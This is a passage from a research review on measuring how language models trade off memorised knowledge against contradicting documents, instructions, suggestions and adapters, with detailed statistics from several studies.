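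Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, reached the opposite conclusion using 450 PopQA questions and five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Each model first gave its own answer and then saw a sentence from a "new source" that contradicted it. In a regression on the logarithms of both page views and edits, the coefficient was −0.918 for page views (p < 0.001) and +0.020 for edits (p = 0.893). The page-view coefficient was about half as large in separate regressions for each model, ranging from −0.38 to −0.50. A switch to base-10 logarithms would explain the difference, but Jeripity Venkata doesn't state the base.

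Jeripity Venkata attributes the disagreement with DynamicQA to the type of fact. PopQA mostly asks about stable facts, such as who directed a film, so edits may reflect routine work by editors. For facts that do change, such as who is prime minister, edits may reflect real changes in the content of the training text.

This explanation is weaker than it looks, because DynamicQA also took its supposedly changeable facts from PopQA. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of DynamicQA's questions have fixed answers. Of the 2,495 facts labeled as changeable, 1,369 had only two edits, which could have been corrections or synonyms. A difference in measurement seems at least as likely to explain the results. DynamicQA counted edits to a single fact, such as the name of Rand Paul's father, whereas Jeripity Venkata counted every edit to the entry on Rand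 Paul.

Dey and colleagues also show that the choice of questions can reverse the result. They compared DynamicQA with MULAN, which uses the type of relation to classify facts as changeable or fixed, and measured how often the chat version of Llama-2 accepted an altered answer. Their prompts began with "Imagine that", which is closer to an instruction than a plain document is. On MULAN, the model accepted the altered answer for 52% of changeable facts and 39% of fixed ones. On DynamicQA, it accepted fewer changes to changeable facts (27%) than to fixed ones (44%).

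Gottesman and colleagues knew what text their models had been trained on. They put a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and had the model complete the same sentence again. The model gave the new answer less often when the subject and the original answer had frequently appeared together in training. It gave the new answer more often when it had switched between right and wrong answers about that fact during training. So facts the model had answered less consistently were easier to change, which is the opposite of what DynamicQA's edit counts suggest. Neither unsteady answers nor edit histories prove that the training text was inconsistent. Where that text is searchable, counting how often it states each rival answer measures consistency more directly.

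### The model's own margin

A researcher can also measure the habit directly. In the glossary study, Wang used the prompt "a word related to doctor is", with no redefinition, and took the margin of "hospital" over "forest" as the prior strength. This margin includes effects of paraphrases and later training that counts can miss. It also shows whether the model is actually more likely to give the supposed habitual answer.

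The method requires access to the model's probabilities. Without that access, a researcher can sample many answers and count them, but an answer that never appears in 100 samples could have a probability of 1% or one in a million. The wording of the prompt can also affect the margin, so averaging over several wordings makes sense.

Answers of different lengths are also hard to compare. A two-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a total probability of 0.25, which puts it at a disadvantage to a one-token answer with a probability of 0.5. Averaging the log-probabilities per token removes this penalty, but the result is no longer the probability of the answer. Wang tried both methods on 44 combinations of model and conflict type. In one combination, switching methods changed the interference from +0.34 to −0.59 nats.

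### Is the correlation built in?

A more serious objection to the margin is that it may be circular, because whether a model overrides an instruction depends on its probabilities for the same two answers. Suppose the model rarely produces "forest", which puts it 2 nats behind "hospital" whatever the prompt. This raises both the measured prior and the margin for the wrong answer under the instruction by 2 nats. Across many items, the two would be correlated even if the word "doctor" had no influence.

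Wang's neutral control largely solves this. Let *a* be the model's general preference for "hospital" over "forest", *w* the additional preference that comes from the word "doctor", and *g* the effect of the redefinition in favor of "forest". If these effects simply add up, the margins are:

| Prompt | Margin in favor of "hospital" |
|---|---|
| "Doctor", no redefinition | *a* + *w* |
| Neutral word, redefined as "forest" | *a* − *g* |
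| "Doctor", redefined as "forest" | *a* + *w* − *g* |

Interference is the third margin minus the second, which equals *w*. The general preference cancels out, so it can't create a correlation. It remains in the measured prior (*a* + *w*) as noise, which tends to make the relationship look weaker. In a real model the effects may not add up so neatly. In a study that counts overrides without a neutral control, the general preference doesn't cancel out and could create a correlation.

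A researcher can obtain an external count without running the model, so if the count predicts overrides, the correlation can't come from using the same probabilities twice. It may still come from some other feature of familiar phrases. Strengthening the prior through further training can address both concerns. When that is impractical, a researcher can rank items by their counts and check that the model's margin rises with the counts.

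### Sorting by judgment

When a habit is hard to count or to express as a choice between two answers, researchers may sort items into weak, medium and strong tiers by judgment, much as Klein did with his types of Stroop text. This takes little effort, but it assumes that what seems familiar to a person is also familiar to the model. The tiers also only rank the items, so the step from weak to medium may be much larger than the step from medium to strong.

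People may not agree on the order either. When annotators checked DynamicQA's questions about disputed facts, their agreement was only 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Prior strength might be easier to judge, but a study should still have several people sort the items independently before seeing any outputs. It should also report how well they agree.

A model can also judge which of two entities is more popular. Mozafari and colleagues had OLMo make these comparisons and turned its choices into a ranking. For entities with low counts, the larger model's ranking correlated weakly with the training counts (0.31), but more strongly than page views did (0.10).

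### What else changes with frequency

Common words tend to be shorter than rare ones and to need fewer tokens. A model may also understand an instruction better when the topic is familiar, which could hide the effect of a stronger prior. Other differences depend on the subject. For example, the logarithm of a country's count in OLMo 2's training text correlates at 0.62 with the logarithm of its area. A researcher might tell a model to name the smaller of two countries, expecting it to name the more famous one out of habit. The more famous country will often also be the larger one, so a model that misread "smaller" as "larger" would make many of the same mistakes.

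One remedy is to match strong-prior and weak-prior items on answer length, number of tokens and grammar. But close matches are hard to find, and the matched items may be unusual.

Regression instead estimates the effect of prior strength while holding other measured variables constant. Wang's regression included word frequency and token counts. After accounting for prior strength, a tenfold difference in word frequency was associated with 0.65 nats more interference. Jeripity Venkata's main regressions included only page views, and the paper lists question type and the popularity of the replacement answer among the variables that might affect the result.

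Regression can't correct for unmeasured variables, and it can also correct for too much. If frequent exposure causes overrides by increasing the model's margin, a regression that holds the margin constant will hide the effect of exposure.

### What each measure can support

| Measure | Claim it can support if labeled overrides rise with it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Count in the model's own training text | Overrides are more common for phrases or facts that the model saw more often | Whether some other feature of familiar text is responsible |
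| Count of the habitual answer relative to its rivals | Overrides are more common when the text favored one answer more consistently | Whether wording, timing or later training changed the habit |
| Wikipedia page views | Overrides are more common for famous subjects than for obscure ones | How often the model saw the particular fact |
| The model's own margin | Overrides are more common when the model has a stronger preference for the habitual answer | Where the preference came from, and how much of the correlation is built in |
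| Tiers assigned by judgment | Overrides are more common for items that people consider more habitual | Whether the same order holds for the model, and how large the steps are |
| Exposures set by an experimenter | Strengthening the prior causes more labeled overrides | Whether habits from ordinary training behave the same way |

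## What curve should override follow as the prior grows stronger?

By ranking conflict items by prior strength, a researcher can predict that override rates will rise as the prior gets stronger, but not how fast or from what point. A flat result is therefore hard to interpret, because the labels may be wrong or the instruction may be so effective that even the strongest prior in the test can't overcome it. A simple equation helps to separate these possibilities.

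### A contest between the prior and the instruction

Let *m* be the prior margin, the habitual answer's lead over the instructed answer when there is no instruction. Let *g* be the push, the number of nats by which the instruction favors the instructed answer. Finally, let *w* be the weight that the prior margin still carries once the instruction is in the prompt. (This *w* is not the word effect from the glossary example.) At a weight of 1 the whole prior margin counts, and at a weight of 0 none of it does. With the instruction present:

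margin in favor of the habitual answer = *wm* − *g*

The language model gives the habitual answer when this quantity is positive, meaning *m* is greater than *g*/*w*. If the model understood the instruction, the result is an override.

When the software samples between the two answers according to their probabilities, the equation gives an override rate of 1 / (1 + exp(*g* − *wm*)). This is a logistic function, which traces an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When the software always takes the more probable answer, each item either always fails or always succeeds. But items differ in ways the equation leaves out, such as how clearly they are worded, so averaging over many of them produces a similar S-shaped curve.

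The table shows results for a weight of 0.5 and two instructions, with pushes of 4 and 12 nats.

| Prior margin (nats) | Margin with push of 4 | Override rate | Margin with push of 12 | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | 5% | −11 | 0.002% |
| 6 | −1 | 27% | −9 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1 | 73% | −7 | 0.09% |
| 14 | 3 | 95% | −5 | 0.7% |

With the weaker instruction, the curve is steepest at a prior margin of 8 nats, where each further nat adds about 12 percentage points. With the stronger one, all four rates are below 1%, so a researcher who ran 100 items at each level would probably see no overrides, or one at the highest level. They might conclude that the prior has no effect, even though its weight is the same under both instructions.

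This is a floor effect, in which rates are too close to 0% to show a difference. In a ceiling effect, they are too close to 100%. With a push of 4 and prior margins of 20 nats or more, every rate would exceed 99%.

The margins don't have this problem because they rise by 2 nats from each row to the next whichever instruction the researcher uses. Studies should therefore report margins beside override rates. If a developer doesn't release probabilities, the researcher can try several instructions in a pilot study and choose one that keeps the rates well away from both extremes. The main test should then use that instruction at every level.

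### The evidence-integration law

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured the terms of a very similar equation, using suggested answers instead of instructions. They gave language models arithmetic problems such as 4 × 28 + 15, along with an answer that supposedly came from a user or a calculator. The suggestion might be 137, when the correct answer is 127. They had already measured how probable each answer was without any suggestion. Their law is:

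final margin = (1 + *a*) × prior margin + evidence tilt

Both margins are the suggested answer's lead over a rival, and the evidence tilt is the boost the suggestion gives that answer. If we measure the rival's lead instead, the signs reverse and the law becomes *wm* − *g*, where the weight *w* is 1 + *a* and the push *g* is the tilt.

A perfect Bayesian gives the prior margin a weight of 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, multiplies the prior odds between two answers by a factor that depends only on the evidence. In logarithms, this means adding the evidence to the whole prior margin. A weight below 1 means that the model discounts its earlier preference when it receives a suggestion.

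All nine models in the arithmetic test did so, with weights ranging from 0.20 for Qwen3-4B to 0.65 for Llama-3.3-70B. The relation between the two margins was nearly linear. Kawada and Kellis put the curvature at no more than 0.02 nats per squared nat, which is negligible over a short range but could shift the margin by 2 nats at a distance of 10 nats.

The weight also depended on the source of the suggestion. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.85 when a user made the suggestion and from 0.00 to 0.44 when a tool did, and every model had a lower weight for the tool. Gemma-4-E4B kept 60% of its prior margin after a user's suggestion and none after a tool's. The weight also varied by subject. Llama-3.3-70B's was 0.64 on arithmetic but 0.17 on logic puzzles. If instructions behave similarly, moving one from the user's message to another part of the prompt could change both the weight and the push, so a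 researcher should keep both its position and its wording fixed.

A push of 12 nats is realistic, since the measured median tilt ranged from 7 to 36 nats depending on the model and source. In the table below, I divide the push by the weight to find the lead the correct answer would need to tie with a user's wrong suggestion. The push excludes any part of the boost that the correct answer also received.

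| Model | Weight | Push (nats) | Lead needed to draw level (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.54 | 6.2 | 11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.66 | 13.2 | 20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.39 | 25.5 | 65 |

At 65 nats, the correct answer would have to start out about 10²⁸ times as probable as the suggested one. These values are typical and individual items vary, but a test on Qwen3-4B could easily show a flat line.

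The acceptance rates show the same effect. Kawada and Kellis compared how often each model accepted suggestions of its most common wrong answer and of other wrong answers it had not produced. Qwen3-4B accepted 98.5% of the former and 92% of the latter, a difference of only 6 percentage points. Gemma-4-31B accepted 65% and 6%, a difference of 59 points. The weights, 0.20 and 0.51, differ by a factor of about 2.5, but the rates alone make the prior seem to matter about ten times as much in Gemma.

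### Why a shallow curve doesn't imply a weak prior

The steepness of an override curve depends on both the weight and the scatter between items. Tripling the scatter in the example with a push of 4 changes the rates to 27%, 42%, 58% and 73%, although the weight is still 0.5. A logistic regression on rates therefore estimates the weight divided by the scatter.

Kawada and Kellis calculated both quantities. For Llama-3.3-70B, the margins gave a weight of 0.64, but the regression on acceptance gave a coefficient of 0.24. The regression coefficient was smaller in every model except Llama-3.1-70B, where the two were nearly equal. They write that the two methods order the models similarly, but the rank correlation between the figures they published is only 0.5. Gemma-4-31B has the second-highest weight and the sixth-highest coefficient. So a steeper curve in one model is poor evidence that its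 priors carry more weight than another model's.

### From suggestions to instructions

Applying the law to instructions is an extrapolation. Nobody told these models to use the suggested answer, so the conflict is more like reading a dubious document than receiving a command. Accepting a suggestion also differs from obeying an instruction, and models often adopted suggested answers they had rejected when asked to check them separately.

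The Bayesian benchmark doesn't apply to instruction override either. A model should give its prior knowledge full weight against a calculator's mistake, but when the instruction is "Redefine π as 462", the prior should ideally get zero weight, or the instruction's effect should be so large that the prior never decides the answer.

The push might also rise with the prior if familiar topics make instructions easier to understand, which would flatten the curve. The equation is still a useful starting point because a researcher can test it by plotting the margin under the instruction against the prior margin and checking whether the points follow a line.

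### The override gap

*The Override Gap* (Cheng, Shi and Li, 2026) applies a similar equation to documents that a model absorbs into its weights. The paper uses Doc-to-LoRA, in which one neural network reads a document and produces an adapter, a small set of changes to a language model's weights. The language model then answers questions with neither the document nor an instruction to obey it in the prompt. One document states that the capital of France has moved to Lyon, but the adapted model still answers "Paris".

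The adapter changes the scores of both answers. Its margin is the amount by which it shifts the contest toward "Lyon", and the document's answer wins if:

adapter margin > prior margin

This is the earlier equation with a weight of 1 and the adapter margin as the push. Cheng and colleagues argue that the adapter margin doesn't depend on how well established the contradicted fact is, because the network that generates adapters never learned to treat corrections differently from new information. The adapter should therefore override strong priors less often than weak ones.

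They measured both margins on 194 questions and found that the inequality gave the right result every time. They call this the strongest validation of their account, but it follows almost entirely from the definitions, because the adapter margin for each question is calculated from the result it is supposed to predict. Suppose the original model favors "Paris" by 6 nats and the adapted model favors "Lyon" by 1. The adapter margin is by definition the sum, 7, which must exceed 6. The agreement could have failed only if a third answer had ranked first.

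Sorting the questions by prior strength is a more informative test. Cheng and colleagues used the original model's average log-probability per token for the contradicted answer. On Gemma-2B, accuracy fell from 68% in the quarter of questions with the weakest priors to 16% in the quarter with the strongest. The results for Mistral-7B look different:

| Average log-probability of the contradicted answer | Questions | Accuracy | Accuracy with a boosted adapter |
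|---|---|---|---|
| −13.9 | 42 | 55% | 76% |
| −7.2 | 86 | 59% | 72% |
| −3.4 | 50 | 58% | 78% |
| −1.7 | 16 | 19% | 75% |

Accuracy is flat across the first three groups and then drops sharply, as if the prior had no effect below a threshold. But the top group has only 16 questions, and the model answered 3 correctly, so the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 7% to 43%. The drop is probably real, but its size and starting point are uncertain.

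The scale could also create the appearance of a threshold. It measures only the probability of the contradicted answer, not its lead over the document's answer. In the first two groups, that probability averaged less than 0.1% per token. Either the model did not habitually give that answer, or it would normally have begun its reply with other words. If few of these questions involved a strong prior, a smooth logistic curve would also look flat across the two groups.

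The model still failed more than 40% of the questions in the first three groups. The adapter may not have captured the document well enough, and the scoring counted any reply without the document's answer as a failure, even if it wasn't the habitual answer either. The failure rates therefore don't measure how often override occurred, even apart from the missing instruction.

### Changing the push instead of the prior

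The last column of the table shows the results after Cheng and colleagues strengthened the adapter in some of the model's layers. Accuracy rose most in the group with the strongest priors, and the differences between groups almost disappeared. On Gemma, the same method raised accuracy by 31 points (from 16% to 47%) in the quarter with the strongest priors and by 14 points in the quarter with the weakest.

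They also increased the adapter's strength in steps on the 69 questions about the best-established facts. As the multiplier rose from 1 to 3, Gemma's accuracy climbed from 46% to 77%, roughly following a logistic curve. Mistral's accuracy reached 77% at a multiplier of 2.5 and then fell slightly, so a stronger adapter evidently can't fix every failure.

For each question, they then looked for the smallest multiplier that produced the document's answer. The average was 1.26 for the facts they considered least established and 1.50 for those they considered most established. A similar search could work for instructions. A researcher could strengthen the instruction until the answer changes and record how much strengthening each item needs, rather than counting failures at one fixed strength. This would give a graded result for every item, including those that never fail under the standard instruction.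 However, there is no obvious way to adjust the strength of an instruction by degrees, and more emphatic wording may also be easier to understand.

One comparison in the study does include an instruction. With the document in the prompt and no adapter, Gemma answered 63.8% of 130 questions as the document required. When the prompt also instructed Gemma to trust the document over its training, accuracy rose to 99.2%, with only one failure. This closely resembles the example with a push of 12. One failure can't show a trend, and the result doesn't show whether stronger priors still narrowed the margin.

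### Did anyone count the training data?

Cheng and colleagues assumed that the prior margin grows with the logarithm of a fact's frequency in the training text, citing earlier work on how small networks store information. They did not count how often any of the facts appeared, and the training texts of Gemma and Mistral aren't public. They sorted the facts into light, medium and deep conflicts by their own judgment, and Gemma's accuracy across those tiers fell only from 58% to 56% to 46%.

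The only check on frequency measured how common the answer's words were in general English, not how common the facts were. Word frequency had almost no correlation with the model's log-probability for the answer (an absolute correlation of about 0.14). Accuracy was actually higher for answers with common words (64%) than for the rest (53%). These results don't refute the assumption, because a common word can be the answer to an obscure question. But they do mean that the fall from 68% to 16% is evidence about the model's own preferences, not about exposure.

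The assumption is still plausible in some cases. A false answer such as "Lyon" has a low and fairly constant count. In a model that reproduced the proportions in its training text, the prior margin would therefore grow by 2.3 nats with every tenfold increase in the true answer's count. With a weight of 0.5, each tenfold increase would multiply the odds of an override by about 3.2, so three of them would raise an override rate of 5% to 14%, then 35%, then 62%. A test based on counts may therefore need items whose frequencies differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

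### Curves that don't run from 0% to 100%

Rana's study of forbidden words provides a curve for a real instruction, although from only one model. With 16 sampled answers per prompt, the forbidden word appeared at these rates:

| Word's probability without the prohibition | Prompts | Answers containing the word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% |
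| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% |
| 0.8 or above | 903 | 44% |

The rate rises but stops well short of 100%, which may be partly because of the probability scale. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.999 have log-odds (the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement) of 2.2 and 6.9, so the top group mixes moderate priors with very strong ones. The three middle groups together span less than 3 nats, which may be why the rate changes so little between them. Rana also fitted a logistic curve to the probability itself, and that curve can't rise above 45% even for a word the model was otherwise certain to use.

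The prohibition's effect also varied a great deal. In the top group, it lowered the word's probability by 0.90 on average when the model's most probable answer complied, and by 0.19 when it didn't. Some of this gap comes from sorting the prompts by outcome, but it suggests that the effect varies widely between prompts with similar priors. The fitted curve accounts for 93% of the variation between the five group averages but predicts individual answers poorly.

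The most probable answer contained the forbidden word on 62 of the 1,004 prompts with the weakest priors. On those 62, the prohibition had raised the word's probability by an average of 0.41, so the push in the equation was negative. A strong prior can't explain such failures, and they would keep the curve above zero however weak the prior became.

A more realistic equation would allow for some items that fail at every prior strength and others that never fail. If 5% of items always fail and 10% never do, the rates in the example with a push of 4 change from 5%, 27%, 73% and 95% to 9%, 28%, 67% and 86%. The curve now has four unknowns: its lower limit, upper limit, midpoint and steepness. Four levels of prior strength can at best determine those values and can't also test the curve's shape, so a study with so few levels should predict a rise rather than a particular curve.

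## Do trained models override more often when the prior is stronger?

In most models tested, the habitual answer persists more when the prior is stronger. The evidence is uneven, though. Experiments that count answers mostly set a model's knowledge against a false document, without instructing the model to believe it. The most careful experiment with instructions measures margins instead of answers.

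### Capitals and their frequency

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. They paired 248 countries with one another's capitals, which made 62,992 prompts. None of the prompts included an instruction to accept the false statement, so the model's prior conflicted with a one-sentence document rather than with an instruction.

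They then counted the names in the training text of Pythia, a family of open models. The models gave the memorized capital more often for countries with higher counts, especially in the larger models.

Models also adopted the false city less often when its name was common than when it was rare, even though "Beijing" should be easier for a model to produce than "Palikir", the capital of Micronesia. Perhaps training on many texts about Beijing also teaches a model which country the city belongs to, making the model less likely to name it as the capital of Poland.

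Yu and colleagues also intervened inside Pythia-1.4b. They found one attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, that consistently favored the memorized city. When they reversed its contribution, the model gave the false city 88% of the time and the memorized one 4%. This is more direct evidence than a correlation would be that stored knowledge produces the memorized answer. However, they found that the method did not necessarily work on other tasks.

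### A replication with 31 models

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the test on 31 models. They could not count how often each country was named in private training data, so they used its frequency in general English text. In 17 models, the memorized answer became clearly more common as frequency rose. The table shows how often six of the models gave the memorized capital.

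| Model | Rarest tenth of countries | Sixth tenth | Most frequent tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 11% | 54% | 75% |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2% | 11% | 66% |
| Ministral-3-Instruct-14B | 63% | 95% | 93% |
| Qwen3-Base-14B | 25% | 30% | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 13% | 9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 2% | 0.3% |

Some of the rise could come from capitals that the models never learned. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters, however, recalled at least 85% of the capitals when nothing contradicted them. Even if every unknown capital belonged to a rare country, the unknown capitals would fill only the lowest one and a half groups, and Pythia-12B's rate keeps climbing well beyond those groups.

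Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations for the flat results. Models trained on far more text may have learned even rare countries well, or general English may not reflect these models' training data. For Qwen3-14B, a floor effect seems at least as likely. The model almost never gave the memorized capital when the prompt asked an ordinary question, but did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the equivalent for another country. A floor effect can't explain the flat results for Qwen3-Base-14B, whose rate stayed near 25% to 30% for most groups.

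They also repeated the false statement. One extra copy raised adoption to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model, and further copies added little. Repetition might therefore vary the strength of an instruction, but probably only in a few coarse steps.

### Prior probability in *ClashEval*

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured the probability a model assigned to its own answer, rather than counting names. They asked 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, first without a document and then with one whose answer they had altered to various degrees. Token probabilities are available for three of the models they tested, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.

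In all six subject areas, the models adopted the document's answer less often when their original answer was more probable. The slopes ranged from about −0.1 to −0.45. At the steepest slope, a model whose original answer had a probability of 0.9 would adopt the document's answer 36 percentage points less often than one whose original answer had a probability of 0.1. At the shallowest slope, the difference would be 8 points.

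The standard prompt was a request to answer the question using the retrieved text, which is weaker than an order to ignore what the model knew. Wu and colleagues also tried two other prompts on a GPT-4 model. In the strict prompt, they told the model to follow the text absolutely and not to rely on previous knowledge. In the loose prompt, they invited it to use reasonable judgment. The model adopted the text's answer less often under the loose prompt, and adoption fell more steeply as the prior got stronger.

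Under the strict prompt, the task tests instruction following, so any decline in adoption means the model failed to obey more often when it was surer of its own answer. The override account predicts this, but the test included no separate check that the model had understood the instruction.

### Familiar words with new meanings

Wang's glossary experiment, in which "doctor" means "forest", is the most thorough graded test with explicit instructions. It has 176 items of four types:

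| Type of redefinition | Items | Example | Instructed answer | Habitual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 80 | "small" means "big" | "big" | "tiny" |
| Arbitrary | 36 | "doctor" means "forest" | "forest" | "hospital" |
| Another meaning or namesake | 30 | "jaguar" means "car" | "car" | "animal" |
| Technical term | 30 | "thread" means "process" | "process" | "sewing" |

Wang presented every item in four ways: as a rule in a game, a glossary entry, a term in a technical document, and a definition that applied to one passage only. Testing 11 open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters produced 7,744 measurements.

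For each one, Wang replaced the familiar word with several neutral words, such as "class", "field" and "record", and averaged the results. The measure of interference is:

interference = average margin with neutral words − margin with the familiar word

The margin is the instructed answer's lead over the habitual one. For "doctor" in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the average margin over six neutral words was 16.64 nats and the margin with "doctor" was 8.03, so interference was 8.61 nats. This is an extreme case, since each model's average interference ranged from 1.31 nats in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to 2.71 in Qwen2.5-7B.

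On average, interference appeared in every model and with every way of presenting the definition. It was largest with the game rule (3.15 nats) and smallest with the technical document (1.75 nats). In about a fifth of cases, the familiar word did not reduce the margin.

### How much does a stronger prior interfere?

Each additional nat of prior strength, measured without the redefinition, was associated with 0.086 nats more interference. Adjusting for word frequency, model size and several other variables raised the estimate to 0.114 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.15). A more cautious analysis that allowed for differences between items and between models gave the same estimate but a much wider interval, from 0.01 to 0.21.

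These slopes are small. If the familiar word had kept its whole effect after the redefinition, each nat of that effect would have reduced the margin by a full nat, so the instruction evidently removed most of it. The true carryover may be greater than a tenth, because the measured prior also includes a general preference for one answer over the other, which tends to flatten the slope. Because prior strength varied by more than 20 nats across the data, even a slope of 0.086 corresponds to a difference of about 1.7 nats in interference, which is similar to the average interference in many of the models.

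The relationship depended heavily on the type of redefinition:

| Type of redefinition | Average interference (nats) | Extra interference per nat of prior strength | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 3.97 | 0.202 | 0.13 to 0.28 |
| Technical term | 2.54 | 0.185 | 0.09 to 0.28 |
| Another meaning or namesake | 2.66 | 0.150 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| Opposite | 1.16 | 0.026 | −0.017 to 0.070 |

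For opposites, the data are consistent with no relationship. A shortage of items probably doesn't explain this, because opposites made up almost half of the set and the interval excludes slopes as large as the other three. Wang points out that these prompts asked for "a synonym of" the word, while the others asked for "a word related to" it, and that this difference in wording might be responsible. Opposites may also be unusual. The word "small" readily brings "big" to mind, so the familiar word may support the instructed answer as well as the habitual one.

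### Interference without wrong answers

A model can show all of this interference and still answer correctly. Gemma favored the correct answer, "forest", by 8 nats even with "doctor" in the prompt. At the slope for arbitrary redefinitions, erasing that lead would take a prior 40 nats stronger, about twice the range of prior strengths in the study.

Wang reports margins but not how often models gave the habitual answer. The method also compares only two candidate answers, and a model writing freely might give a third. The results therefore support the claim that stronger priors push harder against an instruction, but they don't show that override labels would become more common.

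A margin also combines two things that can change separately. Wang investigated this in five of the smaller models with activation patching, which copies a model's internal activity from one prompt into another. Only items with opposites suited this test. Wang copied activity from the neutral prompt at the word being defined, at its new meaning, and at the later mention of the word. This restored almost all of the lost margin.

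When the activity for the new meaning came from a different item, the margin got worse. The habitual answer's score still fell, but the instructed answer's score fell further. So a model's score for the instructed answer may drop without any rise in its score for the habitual one. Studies of overrides should report the two scores separately, since the margin alone can't show which score changed.

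### Five commercial and open models on PopQA

Jeripity Venkata's study of 450 PopQA questions counted actual answers from more capable models. It divided the questions into three equal groups by the monthly page views of their subjects: 27 to 373, 379 to 2,864, and 2,893 to 492,490. For each question, a program picked a false answer of the same kind as the true one, such as a different director, and stated it in a confident sentence.

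In one condition, the model received only this false sentence and the question. In another, it first answered the question from memory, and its answer stayed in the conversation when the next message presented the false sentence as coming from a new source. The model was not instructed to follow the sentence in either condition. The table shows how often models gave the false answer.

| Model | Sentence alone: obscure | Sentence alone: famous | After own answer: obscure | After own answer: medium | After own answer: famous |
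|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 99% | 95% | 88% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 99% | 95% | 86% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 97% | 96% | 97% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% | 72% | 85% | 79% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% | 94% | 64% | 52% | 43% |

After committing to an answer, four of the five models were much harder to persuade about famous subjects than obscure ones. In separate regressions, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of page views lowered the odds of adopting the false answer by 31% to 40%. Gemini's coefficient was also negative, but the pattern disappeared when Jeripity Venkata counted replies that gave neither answer as resistance.

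We can't learn much about Claude or GPT-5.5 from the first two columns because both were at a ceiling. GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer on 149 of 150 obscure questions and 148 of 150 famous ones. Prior strength could easily affect its margins without showing up in those counts.

### Why did answering first matter?

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek adopted the false answer less often when their own earlier reply was in the conversation than when a single message told them what they had said and then gave the false sentence. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 98% with the single message to 84% with its own reply, and DeepSeek's fell from 80% to 53%. Llama's rate hardly changed.

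Jeripity Venkata's explanation is that the model's own reply brings its learned knowledge into real competition with the document. But the reply is also evidence in the prompt, so the model may be weighing two contradictory statements, and it may favor the earlier one when that statement matches what the model learned in training. If a test of override labels lets the model answer first on only some items, the resulting difference could look like an effect of prior strength.

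The gradient may also partly reflect whether the models had learned the answer at all, rather than how strongly they had learned it. Without any document, they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, and they presumably did worse on obscure subjects. In the single-message condition, Llama adopted the false answer on 83% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 57% of those it had got right. The main regressions did not adjust for whether the original answer was correct.

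DeepSeek's replies also pose a scoring problem. About a quarter of its replies after committing gave neither the false answer nor the habitual one, compared with 6% or less for the other models. These replies were spread fairly evenly over the three groups and don't explain DeepSeek's gradient, but they mean that a reply that doesn't adopt the false answer can't be assumed to give the habitual one.

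### What happens when the prompt names the source to use?

Jeripity Venkata then repeated 100 of the questions with explicit instructions. One version told the model to answer only from the document and use no prior knowledge. The other warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge instead. The false sentence was the same in both.

Under the document-only instruction, the five models almost always complied at every level of popularity. Some replies gave neither answer, but none gave the habitual one, so the override rate on these proper conflict items was zero. This doesn't refute the idea that stronger priors cause more overrides, because the instruction may have been too effective for any prior in the set to overcome. There were also only 33 famous subjects, so a model with a true override rate of about 9% could still produce no overrides by chance.

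Under the own-knowledge instruction, the prior favors the instructed answer instead of opposing it, so a stronger prior should lead to fewer failures. The counts below, calculated from the published percentages, show how many times each model gave the document's false answer despite the instruction.

| Model | Obscure (34 questions) | Medium (33) | Famous (33) | Neither answer (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
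| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 1 | 1 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19 | 13 | 9 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 26 | 24 | 13 | 11 |

Failures fell as predicted in Llama and DeepSeek. The other three models show the same tendency, but a difference between four failures and none could easily be due to chance.

The last column makes these results harder to interpret. The paper's overall rates leave out replies that gave neither answer, and comparing them with the rates for each group implies that there were many. Gemini, for example, gave neither the document's answer nor its own original one about half the time. If a model hasn't learned who directed a film, it can't follow an instruction to answer from memory, and its only alternative to declining may be to use the document. Some of the failures on obscure subjects are therefore better described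 as a lack of knowledge than as the document overriding a weak prior.

### An instruction with a loophole

Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, tested instructions of intermediate strength. They generated true and false news passages for 3,629 questions. They first checked which questions each model could answer unaided, which gave two levels of prior strength, known and unknown. The baseline prompt let the model settle conflicts by choosing the answer it judged correct. A second prompt, Verify, gave the passage priority but also asked the model to check the passage's reliability and either answer from it or abstain.

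Their published figures for events before the models' knowledge cutoffs imply the following rates of adopting the false passage's answer:

| Model | Baseline: unknown | Baseline: known | Verify: unknown | Verify: known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 92% | 63% | 92% | 80% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 70% | 92% | 82% |

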